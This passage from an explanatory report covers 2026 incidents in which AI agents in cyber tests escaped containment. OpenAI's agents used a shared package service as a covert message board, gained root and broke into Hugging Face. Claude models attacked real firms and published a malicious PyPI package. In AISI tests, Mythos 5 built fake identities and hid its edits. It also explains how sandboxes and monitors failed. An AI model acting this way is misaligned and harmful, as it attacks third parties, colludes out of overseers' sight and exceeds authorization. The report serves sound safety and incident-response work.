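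But Artifactory had to accept requests from the containers and send requests to the internet, which made it an indirect path between the two. Many agents also shared the same copy of Artifactory and the same login, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could see traces of one another's activity.

### What happened, and what OpenAI had assumed

| Date (2026) | Event | Assumption that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
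| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory | Agents in separate containers cannot communicate |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | A package service will fetch only packages |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory | An ordinary login cannot become an administrator's |
| June 27 | Staff investigated an alert but let the test continue | Apparently, that odd activity in a hacking test was harmless |
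| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | Fixing the known flaw had closed the route |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | The rebuilt Artifactory had no other flaw they could find |
| July 9 | Two agents separately gained root on the virtual machines around their containers | The container would hold |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | A dataset that a user uploads contains only data (Hugging Face's assumption) |
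| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI would notice first if its own agents attacked another company |
| July 20 | OpenAI recognized that its agents were involved | |

The trouble began in training, when agents were given tasks they could not complete. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files in Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but left a file of its own there. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They did not need a security flaw to do this, because the login OpenAI had given them also let them write files.

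OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

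The agents kept their administrator access until July 4, when their heavy use crashed Artifactory. Responders then found an unauthorized user and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, started a fresh copy, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaw. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The repair fixed one flaw, but the agents could still reach Artifactory, which could still reach the internet.

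The repair did not last long. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research, covers the week after the repair. The first runs in its data began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and according to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached an outside website about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8.

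### The intrusion

By the end of July 8, agents had set up a new message board in Artifactory. METR found that about 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents coordinated the work and assigned jobs to others. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its own credentials. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's production servers. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

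The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI found that they had also used other parties' accounts and systems, including an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. The agents used this application as a base for the attack but did not break into Modal itself.

OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did nothing to end it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. When Hugging Face announced the break-in three days later, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

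OpenAI discovered that its agents had entered Hugging Face after a July 19 alert about unusual activity involving the access rights of its own Artifactory. About four hours after the alert, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from Artifactory's container to the machine running it. Staff began stopping the tests more than an hour and a half later. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory, so the two companies would probably have connected the incidents eventually.

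### Why several barriers gave little protection

Suppose an agent has to get past two barriers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in 10,000 attempts (1/100 × 1/100). But if both barriers depend on the same service, and a fault in that service defeats both, they fail together once in 100 attempts, and the second barrier adds no protection against that fault.

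One of the agents that gained root on July 9 had escaped its container, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it when it tried to contact the internet. The agent then went through Artifactory, whose traffic the network had to allow for software installation. Agents had reached the internet the day before, apparently without leaving their containers. The container and the outbound controls were separate barriers, but both allowed traffic to Artifactory.

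OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, which made an escape more likely. If 10,000 agents each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If each has a 1-in-100 chance, about 100 would get out. As with prompt injection, real attempts are not independent, but a single success was enough here because the agent could post its method for the others. Even independent barriers would have needed to be much stronger than in this example.

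The cache shared by Cline's automated jobs created a similar indirect path, and both services were there for a sensible reason. OpenAI could have closed the route through Artifactory by filling it with a fixed set of packages and disconnecting it from the internet, but agents could then have installed only what staff had chosen beforehand. Giving each agent a separate copy of Artifactory would have prevented the message board but not the internet access.

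### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass their tests. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw, according to METR. That is more than the 22% OpenAI found unsolved, perhaps because models solved some tasks by other routes. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets had plenty of time to look for another way to pass, and some agents ran for days. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason could be more likely to reach the message board.

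OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. In METR's account, the agents already had the answers because, within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag and to reject any they had calculated, so they broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

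METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scoring program, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These goals overlapped so much that METR's findings may differ less from OpenAI's account than they seem to. An AI model classified the agents, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

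The agents often recognized that they were going beyond the task. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Some expressed ethical doubts, but METR found that these very rarely changed what they did. Many also acted to help the other agents. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

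Training probably encouraged this behavior. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI had given the model an official tool for collaborating, and thinks it learned from this to cooperate through unofficial channels too. In one training run, agents increasingly shared data they were not supposed to share. Training also rewarded some agents for using access nobody had meant to give them, as in the task with the wrong timestamp.

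The causes METR identified were mostly features of the test itself: impossible tasks, large budgets, a huge number of agents running at once, and a service through which they could find one another. The investigation OpenAI had agreed to did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the safeguards were adequate. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although the same model had powered about 5% of the agents. They say they caught it making errors and cannot rule out that it misled them.

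### Was it the environment or the model?

Some experts put much of the blame on how OpenAI ran the test. The company had told agents to attack software, switched off their filters and left them a route to the internet. Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific American, said letting the agent get as far as it did was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the signs the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier.

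Others see the models' behavior itself as a failure. Transformer, a publication about AI, called the incident "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control", meaning that the models acted in ways their developers did not intend. Each agent's instructions were to use one particular flaw in one program, and breaking into another company was too far from that task to count as following the instructions overenthusiastically. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than a model with malicious goals of its own.

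OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In a later experiment that supports this conclusion, it gave models the same kind of hacking tasks but ran them with the software and standing instructions it uses for Codex, its coding agent. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level, so asking a model to hack does not inevitably lead it to attack outsiders.

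But the same experiment is a good reason not to rely on models behaving well during tests. If different instructions can change the rate a hundredfold, testers can't know in advance how an experimental model will act. They lacked the environment they needed, one that would contain the agents even if they misbehaved.

OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, but that claim is harder to accept now than it was in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. California has since sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.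 Many of the other incidents may have been minor, but agents evidently crossed boundaries in other settings too.

### How the test differed from OpenAI's products

| | The tests | OpenAI's products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Mostly an unreleased research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Released models, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Filters for dangerous cyber work | Off | On |
| Standing instructions | Brief and general | In Codex, instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harm |
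| Checks on risky commands | None by another model | An optional mode in which another model reviews them |
| Room to reason | In some runs, far more than customers can get | Less |

OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. In early experiments, the reviewing model also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. A customer's agent is therefore much less likely to do what these agents did. However, Transformer points out that the UK's AI Security Institute found prompts that get around GPT-5.6's filters in general.

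An agent run at home, such as OpenClaw, normally starts with an internet connection and its owner's credentials, while OpenAI's agents had to find a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet and then search for exposed logins.

### Rebuilding the environment

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, initially cut off all outbound traffic from the containers, and put every container inside a small virtual machine. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model and models derived from it.

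OpenAI designed the new system to allow for the failure of any single part. Two separate sets of network controls surround risky code, one at the sandbox and one around the whole group of machines, and OpenAI added measures to stop the code from changing either. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. This addresses the problem of dependent barriers, provided that nobody later adds a service that both sets of controls have to let through.

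Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

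### The September escape

The new controls failed on September 20. A research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that when the search tool returned nothing useful, the model tried to contact search engines directly, but the network blocked it. The model then found that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

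The agent did little harm. It asked for the capital of France as a test, then sent 18 more questions, most of which contained clues from the task. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), it never identified the blogger. But OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. The designers had blocked web traffic but overlooked a supporting service, much as they had with Artifactory. OpenAI says the training already penalized this behavior, so the penalty was not enough to prevent it.

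Monitoring worked much better than in June. It flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether someone should stop it. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models.

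Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, called it unfortunate that the models could still reach the internet after the summer's security work. She asked in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch and resume.

OpenAI resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause. It had blocked the route at two independent layers, either of which would be enough alone. It had also set teams of its own agents to attack copies of its systems, giving them the code and configuration to help. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agents found ways out of virtual machines, hidden channels between agents, and a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI says it fixed the problems in its own systems,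 but it expects that future models may find others.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in what it calls an "offline world". The agents can still practice searching in a browser, but they see only web pages that OpenAI stored beforehand. This limits what they can learn about a changing web, but it removes the need for a live connection.

OpenAI's staff still need connections to run and monitor experiments remotely, so cutting internet access does not create an air gap. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that truly isolating the servers would require research teams to practically live inside the data centers. Because agents have no legitimate reason to use a staff connection, it is easier to restrict than a service meant for them. It could still give agents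 an indirect path out, and the history of air gaps suggests that moving researchers into the data centers would create others.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now combines restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a barrier around the whole group of machines with monitoring and further alignment training. It also has its strongest models continually try to break out, a sensible way to look for flaws that people would miss. A model must pass a safety review before OpenAI's staff can use it for ordinary work, and another before release.

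OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its models, called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks before producing more output. The output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room breaks down, no research job can get output. The stop does not depend on each job's own code, which should prevent a repeat of September's failed shutdown. However, it stops only the model, so a program that an agent has already started on another computer could keep running.

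OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. A new incident would be a harder test, because OpenAI designed the system after studying this one. The alert on June 27 also came in time, two weeks before the attack, but the people who received it decided to let the agents continue.

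## Claude models on a network wrongly believed to be offline

OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a package service to reach the internet, but in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models already had a connection. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew this was false. All four models entered real organizations' systems while trying to finish an exercise, and only one stopped because it recognized that its target was real.

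### The four incidents

In each test, a model had to attack a simulated network and retrieve a flag. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual cyber filters were off. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the testing company Irregular built all four tests. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack.

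| Model | Route to the internet | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Through other machines in the exercise | Gained administrator access to a machine with a password it found there, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Directly from its own container | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
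| Claude Mythos 5 | With credentials it found in the exercise | Published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Through the machines it was supposed to attack | Broke into one company's system, downloaded files and added a remote-control script | It recognized a real company and stopped |

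Three of the models turned to the internet after having trouble with their intended target. Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to end the task eight times, but the command did not work. The internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 unsuccessful moves against the simulated company before it found the real one. OpenAI's agents had also strayed furthest from their instructions when their tasks were impossible.

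When Anthropic later paused the recorded run and questioned Opus 4.7, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also answered 75% of the time that it was authorized to attack. It had treated any system that it could reach from the exercise, and whose name matched, as part of the exercise. When the researchers asked who had authorized the attack, it always acknowledged that nobody had.

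### The package that 15 systems installed

Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. The company's setup instructions for new developers included installing a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so anyone who registered the name could control what those developers installed. Mythos 5 planned to register it and publish a package that would steal their credentials. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible.

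At first the model noted that publishing to the real PyPI would be an actual attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it soon decided that the internet it had reached was simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was partly because it did not recognize the genuine organizations that vouch for websites' security certificates. The computers' clocks also showed 2026, which it took as a sign that someone had staged the environment.

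Mythos 5 then tried for more than a thousand steps to publish the package. PyPI required an email address, and the email services the model first tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number, tried to use other people's payment credentials, and searched for cryptocurrency to buy one. When all this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Anthropic says that a person doing the exercise would probably have realized by then that the registry was real.

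PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware, so the package probably reached no ordinary developers. Mythos 5 assumed these scanners were scripted characters in the exercise.

One scanner exposed its own credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, even though its purpose was to find malicious ones. The sandbox may have confined the package, but the credentials worked outside it, just as an email token that an owner puts in an agent's virtual machine works outside that machine.

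### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Two of the three affected organizations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its first account.

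The review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the organization that also investigated OpenAI's incident. They included the Opus 4.6 case from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on the first pass flagging the right transcripts and on Claude judging them correctly.

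Reviewing only a sample of transcripts would probably not have been enough to find the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally checked a sample of its test transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random tenth of the runs would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9^6) of including at least one of the six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognize it as an incident.

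Opus 4.6 reached the internet in January, and the internal research model used the same route months later. An open connection is easy to overlook because a program can use it without breaking anything. By contrast, OpenAI's agents crashed a service and left an unauthorized user behind, which prompted staff to look. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to note that, by Anthropic's account, the Claude models did not "escape" their test environment.

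Testing the connection beforehand would have taken much less work than searching transcripts afterwards, but a simple test could have missed the problem. Trying to open a website from the model's own container would have revealed it in the Opus 4.7 test, but might not have in the other three, where the models went through other machines or used credentials they had found. To verify that an agent is offline, testers therefore need to check every machine and account it might gain control of, especially when the exercise asks it to take over machines.

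Anthropic also found problems outside Irregular's tests. It checked recent tests of its own unreleased models and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system. METR also checked its own tests and said in an August 31 update that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

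### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped on its own.

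By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behavior was also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

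Much of the evidence comes from replays, in which the researchers restarted a recorded run from a chosen point, often after editing the transcript, and observed what the model did next.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went outside the exercise in about 45% |
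| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the address was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it of the permitted targets immediately beforehand | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Its activity on the real company's system fell from 69% of replays to 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
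| Internal research model | None; restarted where it had originally stopped | It stopped within 10 actions in 5.5% of replays |

The first result is strong evidence of recklessness, because Mythos 5 was no less likely to act after acknowledging that a target might be real. The last result weakens the encouraging sign from July. If each stretch of 10 actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the internal model would probably have stopped within about 130 actions. But if its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

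The evidence for biased reasoning is a little weaker. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model in the run clearly did so for only about 1%. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the original model had been told there was no internet and the copies had not. But the original model never systematically tested whether it was online. The internal research model did test this and still reached the wrong conclusion.

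Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of replays that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published, the share had fallen to nearly zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had only increased. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the researchers said its answer would stay private.

These methods have limits. A replay starts in the middle of a run, so the model may partly be continuing the harmful behavior in the transcript. The wording of questions affected the answers, and AI models classified most of the results. Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal states, but found only weak signs that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

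Training may partly explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Staff found the second version more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. The company now believes that removing those exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behavior.

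### Repeating the tests in simulation

Anthropic then built new simulated exercises to see how other models would behave from the start. In one, a model could succeed only by going beyond the permitted targets. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. A second set of tests gave models ordinary software tasks they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox.

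| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in ordinary software work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was much more likely to do severe harm than any other model. The later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise they were no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The improvement is clearer in the second test.

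The exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between Mythos 5 and the rest. An automated tester ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in these exercises. Anthropic still finds this worrying, because a model that takes harmful actions in simulations will sometimes mistake the real world for one.

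The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the software tasks, but Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside it in 21% of scenarios. Testers who had run only the software tasks would have greatly underestimated how often the model would do this in the weakened sandbox.

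METR does not seem to have published its findings on the incidents yet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week agreement, with an option to extend, that gives METR broad access to transcripts and staff. METR has said a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Two later METR reports on Anthropic cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that risk report. A November report examined how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that the November report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

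### Would better containment have been enough?

The day after Anthropic's first disclosure, Ross McKerchar argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, that long-established security fundamentals still determine whether an attack succeeds. The models used ordinary techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and reading credentials from an exposed page, and the defenses that stop human attackers would have stopped them too. McKerchar advises organizations to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that it can't.

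Even after changing its view of the models, Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The January case supports this especially well, because Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up and did harm only after it found a way out. McKerchar also sees some value in a model's restraint as an extra layer of defense. He was encouraged that the newest model had stopped, but he wrote this before the replays showed that it rarely did.

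Isolation cannot help when testers connect the agent to the internet on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 because real attackers have internet access and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

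In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic had found no such concealment in its own four incidents. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity on July 28, three days after it began, by flagging data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour.

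Follow-up work on this test makes it harder to blame the models' behavior on a mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that AISI found Mythos 5 continued even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people unrelated to the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. A clear statement that the internet was real had been enough to stop Mythos 5 from uploading the PyPI package by its original route.

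Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model, which Kumari names as Muse Spark, had hacked another company. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### How Anthropic changed its testing

Anthropic says it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its own systems by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. That effort left out its model tests, especially those that partners ran.

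After the incidents, Anthropic paused cyber tests of unreleased models and moved its riskiest internal ones to stronger sandboxes. It also added an automatic monitor that blocks an action if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Partners who test unreleased models without the usual cyber filters now have to follow these rules:

- Run the test in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, unless the test requires internet access, and verify this before every evaluation.
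- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are permitted.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement is false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet is simulated. Instructions probably won't be enough for long runs, though. In the replays, a reminder lost more than half its effect after three turns, and the runs in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

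Giving models a working way to end a broken task could also help. When the researchers told the internal research model that it could quit such a task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. This makes the tests safer but somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker would have internet access.
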